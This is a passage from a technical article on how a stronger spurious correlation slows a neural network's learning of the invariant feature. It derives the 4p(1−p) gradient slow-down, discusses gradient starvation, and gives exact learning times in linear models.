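# How the strength of a spurious correlation delays the learning of the invariant feature

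## The two features, the agreement rate and what counts as learning time

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in a classifier's training data but can fail elsewhere. Many training sets contain both a feature that determines the label in every setting and an easier feature that agrees with the label only most of the time. Neural networks tend to learn the easier feature early in training and often learn the reliable one later. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that their networks took longer to learn the reliable feature when the spurious correlation was stronger, that is, when the easier feature agreed with the label more often.

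The standard illustration is telling cows from camels in photographs. Most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels on sand. The animal's shape predicts the label in every picture, while the ground predicts it in all but a few, such as a cow on a beach or a camel in a meadow. If the backgrounds swap after training, so that every cow stands in a desert, an ordinarily trained classifier becomes much less accurate. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, take this example from earlier work by Sara Beery and colleagues.

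### Features, groups and losses

The core feature, here the animal's shape, determines the label in every setting. Many papers call it the invariant or signal feature. The spurious cue, or simply the cue, is the easier feature, here the ground, which agrees with the label often but not always.

Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and code the cue as +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The agreement rate p is the fraction of training examples where the cue equals the label. The ground carries no information about the animal when p = 0.5 and matches the animal in every training picture when p = 1. With equal numbers of cows and camels, the correlation between cue and label is 2p − 1. Majority examples are those where the cue matches the label, and the rest are minority examples, which make up a fraction q = 1 − p of the training set. A set of 10,000 photographs with p = 0.95 has 9,500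 majority examples and 500 minority examples, which are the cows on sand and the camels on grass.

Studies define an "easier" cue differently. Qiu and colleagues rank features by how long a network takes to learn them through gradient-based training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) place the cue in a single input coordinate, while the core feature is an exclusive-or of two other coordinates, so the label depends on whether those two differ. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) count a feature as simple if it lies along a direction in which the data vary strongly.

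A classifier of this kind outputs a real number f(x), whose sign is the predicted label. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the classifier's confidence. Training minimises the average of a loss, a penalty that depends on the margin of each example. Three losses recur in the theory:

- squared loss, (1 − m)²/2
- logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m))
- exponential loss, e^(−m)

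Gradient descent lowers the average loss by moving the parameters a small step in the direction of steepest decrease. The learning rate sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the direction from a small batch of examples. How much an example affects the step depends on its residual, the part of the label that the current prediction doesn't explain. For squared loss, the residual is proportional to 1 − m, where m is the margin, so it reaches zero at a margin of 1 and the weights can converge to finite values. The corresponding factor is 1/(1 + e^m) for logistic loss and e^(−m) for exponential loss. Neither factor ever reaches zero, so when a classifier can get every training example right, its weights keep growing, but more and more slowly.

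### Converting the notation

The literature has no common notation. Qiu and colleagues write λ for the agreement rate, but LaBonte and Muthukumar write λ for the minority fraction, so a larger λ means a stronger correlation in the first paper and a weaker one in the second. Holstege and colleagues use κ for the agreement rate and ρ for the correlation. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses ρ for the share of examples that conflict with the cue.

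| Work | Symbol | Equivalent | Value when the cue is right on 90% of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and colleagues | p | p | 0.9 |
| Qiu and colleagues | λ | p | 0.9 |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | λ | q | 0.1 |
| Holstege and colleagues | κ | p | 0.9 |
| Holstege and colleagues | ρ | 2p − 1 | 0.8 |
| *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* | ρ | q | 0.1 |

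The letter p also stands for the number of neurons in the theory of Qiu and colleagues and in that of LaBonte and Muthukumar, and for the number of input dimensions in parts of Holstege and colleagues' work.

### The question

If p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the cue becomes only a little more reliable, but minority examples become ten times rarer. Does the core feature take slightly longer to learn, or ten times longer?

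T(p) is the learning time at agreement rate p, with the core feature, architecture, learning rate and starting weights held fixed. As p approaches 1, T(p) could level off at a finite value or grow without bound. If it grows, the form of the growth matters a great deal. When q = 1 − p is 0.001, a delay proportional to log(1/q) is about 7 times the constant of proportionality, while a delay proportional to 1/q is 1,000 times its constant.

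The definition of learning time used here comes from Gning and Dohmatob (2026), whose *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* studies models that fit their training data long before they generalise. The learning time is the first moment at which a quantity S that changes during training reaches a threshold δ, and it is infinite if S never does. Their model contains no spurious cue (its extra features are noise unrelated to the label), but the same definition applies when there is one. The definition does not specify which quantity S should be, and published studies choose different ones.

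### Three measures of learning the core feature

The differences are easy to see in a small model where the classifier's output is a times the core feature plus b times the cue, with both features coded as ±1. The margin is then a + b on every majority example and a − b on every minority example.

**Output contribution** is how much the core feature contributes to the output, which is a in this model. Nagarajan and colleagues track a relative version, the cue's weight divided by the length of the whole weight vector, because raw weights grow forever under logistic loss and a fixed threshold on them is not very informative. LaBonte and Muthukumar track the length of each neuron's weights along the core and cue directions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) similarly splits the network's raw outputs and reports that the part due to spurious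 features converges much faster than the part due to core features.

**Minority accuracy** is the share of minority examples that the classifier gets right. In the small model, it jumps from 0 to 100% when a overtakes b, whatever the size of a. A classifier that uses only the cue scores 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. Qiu and colleagues use a related measure called core correlation, which is the average product of the core feature and the predicted sign over data balanced between the two groups. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it equals minority accuracy when the network gets every majority example right. Qiu and colleagues define learning time as the number of epochs until core correlation reaches 0.95, which is equivalent to 97.5% accuracy on balanced data.

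**Decodability** measures whether the core feature is present in the network's internal representation, even if the output makes little use of it. At the end of each epoch, Qiu and colleagues fitted a new logistic regression to predict the core feature from the network's last-layer representation, using up to 2,000 examples from a group-balanced validation set. They scored it on up to 2,000 further examples and called the result decoded core correlation.

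These measures can give conflicting results for the same network. With a = 1 and b = 2, the core feature contributes substantially to the output and a retrained last layer could read it perfectly, yet the classifier gets every minority example wrong. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the core feature contributes only slightly, but the classifier gets every minority example right. The measures can even differ on whether the learning time is finite. When p = 1, the two features are identical on every training example, so if both weights start at zero, they remain equal as they grow. Under logistic loss, a eventually passes any fixed threshold, but a − b stays at zero and the classifier never learns to get a minority example right.

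Gning and Dohmatob found a related gap in a model with no cue. Test accuracy in their model depends on the ratio of the core weight to the total size of the noise weights, and reaching 95% requires a ratio of about 1.64. The core weight can therefore be close to its final value while the remaining noise weights keep accuracy below 95%.

Decodability is informative only when the network has to construct the core feature. In a linear model whose input already contains that feature as a coordinate, a retrained layer can read it before training begins. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues note that the decoded core correlation of pretrained networks is often exceptionally high from the start. A poor score from a readout fitted on skewed data may also reflect the readout rather than the representation. Holstege and colleagues fitted logistic regression to 1,000 synthetic examples with p = 0.9 and a cue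 with five times the scale of the core feature, and the fitted model relied heavily on the cue. Fitting the readout on group-balanced data, as Qiu and colleagues do, removes the cue's advantage in predicting the label.

A study's results are easier to interpret when it reports more than one measure. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two training algorithms on Qiu and colleagues' type of dataset and reports both test accuracy and decoded core correlation. Both were higher for the Adam optimiser than for plain stochastic gradient descent. Minority accuracy matters most to someone who will use the classifier where the cue fails, while decodability matters to someone who plans to retrain the last layer anyway.

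### Steps, samples and epochs

Learning time can be measured in steps, each of which is one update of the parameters. Theorists often use continuous time instead, which is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore means that it takes about twice as many steps to reach the same continuous time.

In online training, every batch consists of freshly drawn examples, so the number of samples used is the batch size times the number of steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove a result for very small starting weights in which the number of steps matches, up to constant factors, that in an earlier analysis of the same task without a cue. The batches must be far larger, however, so training requires far more samples.

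An epoch usually means one pass over a fixed dataset. Qiu and colleagues also use the word for their online experiments on synthetic data, where an epoch is 10,000 fresh examples in batches of 64, or about 156 steps. At p = 0.99, such an epoch contains about 100 minority examples, and slightly more than half of the batches contain none.

A fixed dataset of 20,000 photographs at p = 0.99 contains only 200 minority examples, and every epoch repeats the same 200. A large network can memorise them by their individual details without learning the shape of a cow, so a delay measured in online training may not carry over to a finite dataset.

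### Why a delay is surprising

When the core feature is fully predictive, a classifier can ignore the ground without losing accuracy, so it is not obvious that a spurious cue should slow learning. Even the most accurate classifier would use the ground if shapes were ambiguous in some of the photographs, but a fully predictive core feature leaves no missing information for the ground to supply.

Nagarajan and colleagues sharpened the point by defining a class of "easy-to-learn" tasks, with five constraints that each exclude a cruder reason for relying on the cue:

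- The core feature predicts the label perfectly.
- Its distribution is the same in training and in testing.
- Given the label, the cue is independent of the core feature, so that a cow's build has no bearing on the ground beneath it.
- The cue takes only two values in training.
- The input lists the core feature and the cue side by side, which leaves the classifier nothing to disentangle.

Qiu and colleagues' synthetic datasets meet the same constraints, but they can violate the second when the cue takes one value more often than the other.

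The simplest such task has a core feature equal to y and a cue equal to y with probability p and −y otherwise. Its data occupy four points, one for each pairing of animal and ground. On these points, the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, puts no weight on the cue at any p below 1. Gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss converges to this classifier in direction if training runs forever. But when Nagarajan and colleagues trained on 2,048 such examples for a finite time, the cue's share of the weights seemed to stall at a level that rose with p. Changing p affected only how fast training approached the eventual solution.

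With richer data, the solution itself can change. When the core feature was a high-dimensional encoding of handwritten digits, even the max-margin classifier relied on the cue, and its accuracy under a reversed cue fell steadily as p rose. Their explanation is that fitting a few minority examples through the core feature takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset that way, so a classifier that uses the cue for the majority needs smaller weights overall. This effect changes the solution that training reaches. The slow-down on the four points occurs without this effect, so it must come from the path that training takes.

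A strong cue delays learning of the core feature partly because it leaves little accuracy to gain. A classifier that uses only the ground already gets a fraction p of the training examples right, so at p = 0.99 learning the animal's shape can add at most one percentage point of training accuracy. Qiu and colleagues traced the delay to the core feature's gradient, which, once a network has fitted the cue, is only 4p(1 − p) times what it would be with no correlation.

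## How fitting the cue shrinks the gradient for the core feature

The factor 4p(1 − p) comes from a calculation about a classifier that already uses the ground in the photographs but not yet the animal's shape. The small model's output is a·c + b·s, where c is the core feature, which always equals the label y, and s is the cue. The loss is logistic, and a is still zero.

### The best output from the cue alone

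With a = 0, the margin is b on every majority example and −b on every minority example, so the average loss is

p·log(1 + e^(−b)) + q·log(1 + e^b).

Its derivative with respect to b is σ(b) − p, where σ(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−b)) is the sigmoid, the function that converts an output into a probability. The loss is convex in b, so it has a single minimum, where σ(b) = p. Solving for b gives

b = log(p/q) = log(p/(1 − p)).

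This number is the log-odds that the cue is right. A classifier that uses only the grass cue does best by giving "cow" a probability of p when grass is present, because that is how often an image with grass shows a cow. In Lemma 2, Qiu and colleagues prove the same for a cue that spans several input coordinates. Among all functions of those coordinates, log(p/q) times the cue has the lowest logistic loss.

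The log-odds grow slowly, from 2.2 at p = 0.9 to 4.6 at p = 0.99 and 6.9 at p = 0.999. A larger b would make the classifier more confident on the majority, but the extra loss on the few minority examples would outweigh the gain.

### What remains for the core feature

At the optimal b, the logistic residual 1/(1 + e^m) equals 1 − σ(b) = q on each majority example and σ(b) = p on each minority example. At p = 0.99, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for each cow on grass (residual 0.01) but only 0.01 for each cow on sand (residual 0.99).

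Gradient descent raises a at a rate equal to the average of residual × y × c over the training set. Since c equals y, this rate is the average residual, which we call the "push". The majority makes up a fraction p of the examples and has residual q, while the minority makes up a fraction q and has residual p. Each group therefore contributes pq, so the total push is 2pq.

With no correlation, the best b is zero, so every residual is 1/2 and the core feature's gradient has magnitude 1/2. Dividing 2pq by this magnitude gives the slow-down factor, 4pq = 4p(1 − p).

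In a set of 10,000 photographs at p = 0.99, the 9,900 majority residuals of 0.01 add up to 99, and so do the 100 minority residuals of 0.99. The total is 198, compared with 5,000 for the same number of photographs with no correlation.

| p | Best cue weight, log(p/q) | Push from each group, pq | Total push, 2pq | Slow-down factor, 4pq | Implied delay, 1/(4pq) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
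| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.0475 | 0.095 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 | 0.0396 | 25 times |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.000999 | 0.001998 | 0.003996 | 250 times |

Going from no correlation to 90% agreement shrinks the core feature's gradient by less than a factor of three. Close to p = 1, the gradient is multiplied by roughly 4q, so making minority examples ten times rarer makes the implied delay about ten times longer.

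The calculation carries over to a neural network, where the network must construct c itself. In Lemma 3, Qiu and colleagues split the network into a part that outputs log(p/q) times the cue and a remainder that outputs about zero. The gradient for any weight in the remainder is an average over examples, in which each example counts in proportion to its residual. Frequency times residual is pq for both groups, so the two groups count equally, as they would in a dataset with no correlation. The remainder therefore trains as if on balanced data, with its gradient multiplied by 4pq.

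A smaller gradient delays learning because, when every gradient in the remainder shrinks by the same factor, its weights follow the same path, only more slowly. A stage that takes 1,000 steps without a correlation takes about 25,000 at p = 0.99. This argument holds only while the remainder's output stays near zero, so the delays in the table apply to the early part of core learning. Total learning times need a separate calculation.

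### Other losses

Squared loss gives the same factor. With a = 0, the average loss is p(1 − b)²/2 + q(1 + b)²/2, which is lowest at b = p − q = 2p − 1. The residual 1 − m is then 2q on the majority and 2p on the minority. Weighted by frequency, each group contributes 2pq, so the total is 4pq, compared with 1 when there is no correlation.

The two losses give the same factor because, under both, the best cue-only classifier reproduces the average label for each value of the cue, which is 2p − 1 on grass. Under squared loss, the output equals this average, and under logistic loss, the probability computed from the output implies it. The logistic residual is therefore exactly half the squared-loss residual on every example, and the half cancels in the ratio. The factor also equals 1 − (2p − 1)², the share of the label's variance that the cue leaves unexplained.

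With exponential loss, the best cue weight is instead ½·log(p/q), and the gradient for the core feature is 2√(pq) times its value without a correlation. This ratio is the square root of the slow-down factor, so the implied delay at p = 0.99 is about 5 times rather than 25. Exponential loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, which keeps the cue's weight lower and leaves more residual on the majority.

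### Why half the push comes from the majority

At the optimal b, the examples that contradict the cue supply exactly half of the gradient for the core feature, so the core feature also learns from the examples that agree with the cue.

The majority raises the cue's weight b, while the minority lowers it. This weight stops changing when the two effects cancel, which means that frequency times residual is the same for both groups. Both groups raise the core feature's weight a, since the core feature is right on all examples, so their equal contributions add up and each group supplies half of the gradient for a. This argument doesn't depend on the form of the loss, so the equal split also holds for exponential loss.

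Each minority example contributes far more to the core feature's gradient than each majority example. At p = 0.99, one cow on sand contributes as much as 99 cows on grass.

Minority examples also preserve the majority's contribution to the core feature's gradient, because they limit how confident the classifier becomes in the ground. Suppose someone deletes the 100 minority photographs once the classifier has fitted the cue. The summed residual falls at once from 198 to 99. Without the minority to limit it, the cue's weight b keeps growing, and the remaining 99 shrinks towards zero. Reweighting the minority therefore helps the core feature both by adding to its gradient directly and by lowering the cue's weight.

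### When the assumptions fail

Lemmas 2 and 3 describe a single point in training, where they assume that the network has fully fitted the cue, a separate part of the network did the fitting, and the remainder outputs about zero. Qiu and colleagues do not prove that training reaches this state, and they say that proving the two parts stay separate looks particularly hard. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the earlier analysis compares gradients under layer-by-layer training and does not cover the network's test error.

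When the cue is only partly fitted, with weight b, and the core feature's weight a is still 0, the push on the core feature is p − (2p − 1)·σ(b). At p = 0.99, this falls from 0.5 at b = 0 to 0.27 at b = 1, 0.13 at b = 2 and 0.02 at the log-odds of 4.6. The cue has no effect on the push at the start of training, when b = 0. Lemma 1 of Qiu and colleagues confirms this for a network: relative to irrelevant inputs, the core feature's initial gradient does not depend on p, while the cue's is proportional to p − 1/2. LaBonte and Muthukumar also find no suppression of the core feature in the first phase of training, when both features grow geometrically and the cue only has a head start. According to Qiu and colleagues, a simpler cue delays the core feature more because the network fits the cue sooner, so the gradient drops earlier.

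The cue may also take too long to reach the log-odds. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the cue grows at a rate proportional to p − σ(M), where M is the average size of the margin it produces. Growth would therefore stop at M = log(p/q), as in Lemma 2. Their main theorem covers correlations so strong that the cue is still growing when the analysis ends. The core feature's gradient is then still falling, so no single factor describes how much it shrinks throughout the run.

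LaBonte and Muthukumar also study an idealised single neuron that responds to both the cue and the core feature. Once the neuron has fitted the cue, its core weights grow at the rate 2pq·log(p/q). The logarithm appears because learning the cue enlarges the neuron's output weight, which multiplies the gradient for everything else the neuron detects. As p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, this rate falls by a factor of about 4.3, while 2pq alone falls by a factor of 9.1. Sharing a neuron would therefore soften the slow-down, but the idealised model treats an upper bound on the core feature's growth as the actual rate.

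Lemma 4 of Qiu and colleagues suggests the opposite for ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If each of a neuron's cue weights is larger than all of its core weights put together, the core feature cannot change whether the neuron is active. If the rest of the network also responds to the core feature equally strongly on every example, the gradient on those core weights is exactly zero. Neurons that have specialised in the cue then contribute nothing to learning the core feature, and a small network may not have enough other neurons to learn it.

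*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* questions whether the cue subnetwork is stable. It tracks individual neurons in an image network trained on coloured digits, where colour is the cue, and finds that neurons dominated by the cue often do not remain so at a high learning rate. In a smaller network, single large updates undid the growing use of colour, presumably after the network had misclassified minority examples. Each such reset would put b below the log-odds and briefly raise the core feature's gradient above 2pq, so the factor probably overstates the delay at high learning rates.

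A gradient 25 times smaller makes the parameters move 25 times more slowly only if step size is proportional to gradient size, as in plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If the gradients contained little noise, this would cancel much of a uniform reduction in their size. *The Rich and the Simple* reports better core learning under Adam, which fits this explanation, although the paper attributes it to Adam's tendency to learn richer features.

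### When the network learns both features together

The factor 4pq is most seriously wrong when the network learns the core feature at the same time as the cue. It is valid only if the cue's weight has reached log(p/q) while the core feature's weight, a, is still near zero, which requires the network to learn the cue much faster than the core feature.

Without that gap, if a and b both start at zero in the small model, the majority raises them equally, while the minority raises a and lowers b. The core weight a therefore stays above the cue weight b from the first step, and the classifier never gets a minority example wrong. By the time both weights are close to 1 at p = 0.99, the push on the core feature is about 0.12, compared with 0.27 at a = 1 for a classifier without a useful cue. The core feature is learned about 2.2 times more slowly at that point because both features help fit the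 majority.

Qiu and colleagues observed both patterns in neural networks at p = 0.9. When each feature was a parity, the product of several ±1 inputs, the network first matched a 4-input cue almost perfectly and only later learned a 10-input core feature. A network can make little progress on a parity until it has found all the inputs. A staircase function is the sign of a sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new input. With a 7-input staircase as the cue and a 14-input staircase as the core feature, the network learned both concurrently. They consider staircases more representative of real data, which produces similar learning curves. If so, the clean separation behind Lemma 3 may be unusual outside parity tasks.

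*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) proves, for a different model, that gradient descent on data from two training environments also learns the invariant and spurious features at the same time. When the spurious signal is stronger on average, the network's response to it stays larger throughout training, but the response to the invariant feature keeps growing as long as that feature has a non-trivial correlation with the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* derives that the network learns the cue faster early in training, using an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model. This does not establish that the network finishes learning the cue before it starts learning the core feature.

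In the small model, the gradient for the core feature shrinks as the cue's weight b rises, until b reaches its optimal value. A partly fitted cue therefore slows the core feature less than a fully fitted one at the same core weight. The fitted-cue calculation overstates the slow-down when a network learns the two features together.

### Why the brake weakens later

Once the network has partly learned the core feature, the cue's best weight is no longer log(p/q). Qiu and colleagues extend the calculation by fixing the core feature's contribution at a and choosing b to minimise the loss. They assume that the core contribution is the same size on every example and that the cue's weight stays at its optimum as a grows. The optimum satisfies

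p·(1 − σ(a + b)) = q·(1 − σ(a − b)),

which is the same balance between majority and minority as before. The total push on the core feature is twice the left-hand side. Dividing by the push on a classifier that has the same a but no correlated cue gives their slow-down ratio,

2p·(1 − σ(a + b)) / (1 − σ(a)).

At a = 0, this reduces to 4pq. Solving the balance equation for larger values of a gives the following slow-downs, each the reciprocal of the ratio:

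| Core contribution a | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 times | 25 times | 250 times |
| 1 | 2.1 times | 14 times | 135 times |
| 2 | 1.8 times | 8.3 times | 63 times |
| 4 | 1.7 times | 5.4 times | 21 times |
| No upper limit | 1.7 times | 5.0 times | 16 times |

Two changes explain the decline. As a grows, the core feature accounts for more of the prediction and the cue's optimal weight falls, from 4.6 at a = 0 to 2.9 at a = 2 when p = 0.99. The residual of the classifier without a correlated cue also shrinks, so its gradient for the core feature falls from 0.5 to 0.12 over that range. With the cue, the gradient falls only from 0.020 to 0.014. The ratio between the two gradients moves closer to 1 mostly because learning slows down in the classifier without a correlated cue. Learning with the cue does not speed up in this model.

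The falling cue weight b does make minority accuracy easier to reach. If b had stayed at 4.6, a would have had to pass 4.6 to overtake it. Because b falls, a overtakes it at about 2.6 instead.

When a is very large, logistic loss is almost identical to exponential loss, so the ratio approaches the exponential value of 2√(pq) and the cue's weight, b, approaches ½·log(p/q). Qiu and colleagues state that b goes to zero in this limit, but that does not follow from the balance equation. The cue's share of the weights does go to zero, because a keeps growing while b stays finite. This agrees with the max-margin classifier on the four-point task, which gives the cue no weight.

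When the correlation is strong, the network therefore keeps some weight on the cue even after learning the core feature well. At p = 0.99, the best cue weight never drops below about 2.3. Qiu and colleagues offer this as a reason their networks retained strongly correlated cues long after the core feature appeared.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) had already described how one learned feature can deprive another of gradient, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, and named the effect gradient starvation. They considered two features that occur only in one class, so either one identifies the class with certainty. One is present in every example of the class and the other in only a fraction of them. Learning the common feature reduces the residual on the examples that contain both, which leaves little gradient for the rarer one.

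Their theorem bounds the resulting imbalance. Suppose the rarer feature appears in 10% of the class and training stops when the network assigns the correct class a probability of at least 99.99% on every training example from that class. The network then assigns the correct class a probability of at most 72% on an example that contains only the rarer feature. The proof requires linearly separable data and starting weights for which examples from different classes activate different neurons.

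They also brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs, then trained a standard deep network on the altered photographs. It classified the altered test images perfectly but scored 43.2% on unaltered ones, worse than guessing. Brightness agreed with the label on every training image, so p = 1 and there were no minority examples.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea for networks trained with cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. They approximate the network as linear in its parameters and decompose the training data into orthogonal features, each with a strength. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. Their main theorem shows that when two features are slightly coupled, the stronger one starves the weaker. The theorem includes weight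 decay, a penalty on large weights that gives training a finite end point, and it describes the network's response at that end point but not how long a feature takes to learn.

In their simplest experiment, they trained a two-layer network on two curved classes of points in the plane. When no straight line separated the classes, the network used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly made the classes linearly separable by a narrow margin, and the network then relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, several standard regularisers and a switch to Adam did not change this. In the first arrangement, the few points that the horizontal coordinate could not classify kept the loss from vanishing, much as the minority examples do here.

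If small residuals cause the problem, limiting the network's confidence should reduce it. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, called spectral decoupling. A variant of the penalty with four tuned settings raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 40% to 83% on photographs of faces where hair colour correlated with gender. On coloured digits, the penalty raised accuracy under a reversed colour correlation from 24% to 68%. This is a less direct test of the mechanism here, because 25% of the digit labels were wrong and colour predicted the training labels better than shape did.

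Gradient starvation and the factor 4pq have the same cause. A feature that already explains the label reduces the residual that drives the learning of other features. But the theories vary different quantities, and starvation depends on how strong or how frequent the features are. It can occur even when they never disagree. It fits a family of explanations that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, in which both features fully predict the label and the spurious one is simpler. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate starvation with an example from earlier work, a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by learning to follow the arrows.

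When the agreement rate p is below 1, a few arrows in the book point to the wrong move. Those positions limit how much the network can rely on the arrows, so the gradient for learning chess settles at 2pq instead of continuing to fall. At p = 1 there is no such limit, so under logistic loss the cue's weight can grow without bound and the core feature's gradient shrinks towards zero.

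## Exact learning times in linear models, and whether the delay diverges

The size of the gradient at one moment does not determine the total learning time, because the residuals change throughout training. The small model with output a·c + b·s has an exact solution for the whole run when both weights start at zero and gradient descent runs in continuous time t. In these solutions, the delay levels off for some measures of learning and diverges for others, even within a single run.

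### Two margins that evolve separately

The margins are easier to follow than the weights. Let u = a + b be the majority margin, v = a − b the minority margin and r(m) the residual factor of the loss at margin m. Gradient descent raises a at the rate p·r(u) + q·r(v) and b at the rate p·r(u) − q·r(v). Adding and subtracting these rates gives

du/dt = 2p·r(u)

dv/dt = 2q·r(v).

The equation for each margin does not involve the other. Both margins start at zero and follow the same curve F at different speeds, so u = F(2pt) and v = F(2qt), where F depends only on the loss. The core weight is their average, a = ½[F(2pt) + F(2qt)], and the cue weight is half their difference.

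The time for the minority margin to reach a given level is therefore exactly proportional to 1/q for any loss function. Reaching that level takes 50 times as long at p = 0.99 as with no correlation, and 500 times as long at p = 0.999.

The majority examples alone, however, can raise the core weight. As p approaches 1, a approaches ½F(2t), so the core weight passes any threshold below half the highest value F can approach within a bounded time, however rare the minority is. A higher threshold requires a contribution from the minority margin, so the time again grows as 1/q.

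### Squared loss

For squared loss, F(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so the core weight is

a = 1 − ½(e^(−2pt) + e^(−2qt)).

The same formula follows from the general least-squares solution in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018), which gives the exact path of gradient descent from zero for any inputs, in terms of the matrix of average products between inputs. Here that matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 2p − 1 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2p and 2q. In linear models generally, the eigenvalues determine how fast training learns each direction (*Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, 2026). The fast direction raises both weights, and the slow one raises the core weight while lowering the cue weight.

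F never exceeds 1 under squared loss, so the dividing line for the core weight is 0.5.

| p | Time to core weight 0.4 | Time to core weight 0.5 | Time to core weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.7 | 80 |
| 0.999 | 0.80 | 2.6 | 805 |
| 1 | 0.80 | never | never |

The time to 0.4 levels off, while the time to 0.5 grows roughly logarithmically. The time to 0.9 is about 0.8/q once the correlation is strong, because the fast exponential has decayed by then and the slow one has to fall to 0.2. A researcher would therefore conclude that the correlation hardly matters with a threshold of 0.4, but would find an unbounded delay with a threshold of 0.9.

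At exactly p = 1, the slow eigenvalue is zero and the core weight approaches 0.5 but never passes it. The general solution covers this case with a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out directions in which the inputs never vary.

With p just below 1, the core weight first settles near 0.5 and then climbs very slowly to 1. At t = 10, the runs with p = 0.9999 and p = 1 are nearly indistinguishable, although they end at different classifiers.

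### A cue of larger scale

In the equal-scale model, the core weight grows quickly at first because the majority examples drive the growth of both it and the cue's weight. A cue with larger input values removes that advantage. If the cue takes the values ±B instead of ±1, the gradient for its weight is B times larger and each change in that weight has B times the effect on the output, so the cue's contribution to the output changes B² times faster.

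For very large B, the cue always sits at its best value given the current core weight. Under squared loss that value is (2p − 1)(1 − a), and substituting it into the equation for a gives

da/dt = 4pq·(1 − a), so a = 1 − e^(−4pqt).

In this limit, the slow rate equals the slow-down factor 4p(1 − p) and applies to the entire run. Reaching any threshold takes exactly 1/(4p(1 − p)) times as long as it would with no correlation, so the delay does not level off at any threshold. The limit is a good approximation even at moderate scales. At p = 0.99, the slow rate is 0.0396 in the limit and 0.038 for a cue with B = 5, compared with 0.02 at equal scale.

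The slow rate near p = 1 is therefore about twice as high for the large cue as for the cue of equal scale. At p = 0.99, the core weight reaches 0.5 later with a very large cue than with one of equal scale (after 17.5 units of time instead of 1.7), but it reaches 0.9 sooner (after 58 units instead of 80).

A large cue also makes the classifier misclassify minority examples, which never happens at equal scale. The minority margin first falls close to −(2p − 1) and becomes positive only at t = log(2p)/(4pq), which is about 17 at p = 0.99 and 173 at p = 0.999. At p = 1, the core weight converges to 1/(1 + B²), or about 0.04 for B = 5.

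*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) uses the same quantity, the Schur complement, to measure how strongly the two features are correlated. Here, the Schur complement is the variance left in one feature once the other is known.

They study the final solution of regression rather than the time taken to reach it. Without a penalty on the weights, and with enough data to determine the solution, linear regression does not rely on the cue, on average over the label noise. This matches the exact solution, where the cue weight eventually returns to zero for any p below 1. A ridge penalty, which is proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, leaves some reliance on the cue. The penalty with the lowest test loss on data like the training set lies in a range where strengthening the penalty increases this reliance.

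Adding a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the small model changes the final core weight to ½[2p/(2p + λ) + 2q/(2q + λ)]. With λ = 0.02, this weight is 0.98 when there is no correlation but only 0.745 at p = 0.99. A penalty that has little effect on balanced data can therefore prevent the core weight from ever reaching 0.9, which it would reach after a long delay without the penalty. This happens because λ is no longer small compared with the slow eigenvalue 2q.

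In some linear models with a cue, the rate of learning does not fall to zero as the cue becomes more reliable. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solved the training dynamics of a linear classifier trained online under squared loss on two clusters of high-dimensional points. A point's cluster is the cue, and a separate core direction determines its label. The classifier first aligns with the line between the clusters and later turns towards the core direction. In their example, where the cue alone classifies 90% of points correctly, the two stages have timescales of about 0.12 and 20 training examples per input dimension.

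Those timescales depend on the distance between the clusters and the variance within each one, and the agreement rate does not appear in them. In that model, agreement can rise because the line between the clusters tilts towards the core direction, and each cluster still has plenty of variation for learning that direction. In the two-feature model, the only variation that separates the core feature from the cue comes from the minority examples, so it disappears along with them. The 1/q law therefore describes cues that are rarely wrong but completely wrong when they are, such as the ground under a cow, and need not hold for every kind of correlation.

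### Exponential and logistic loss

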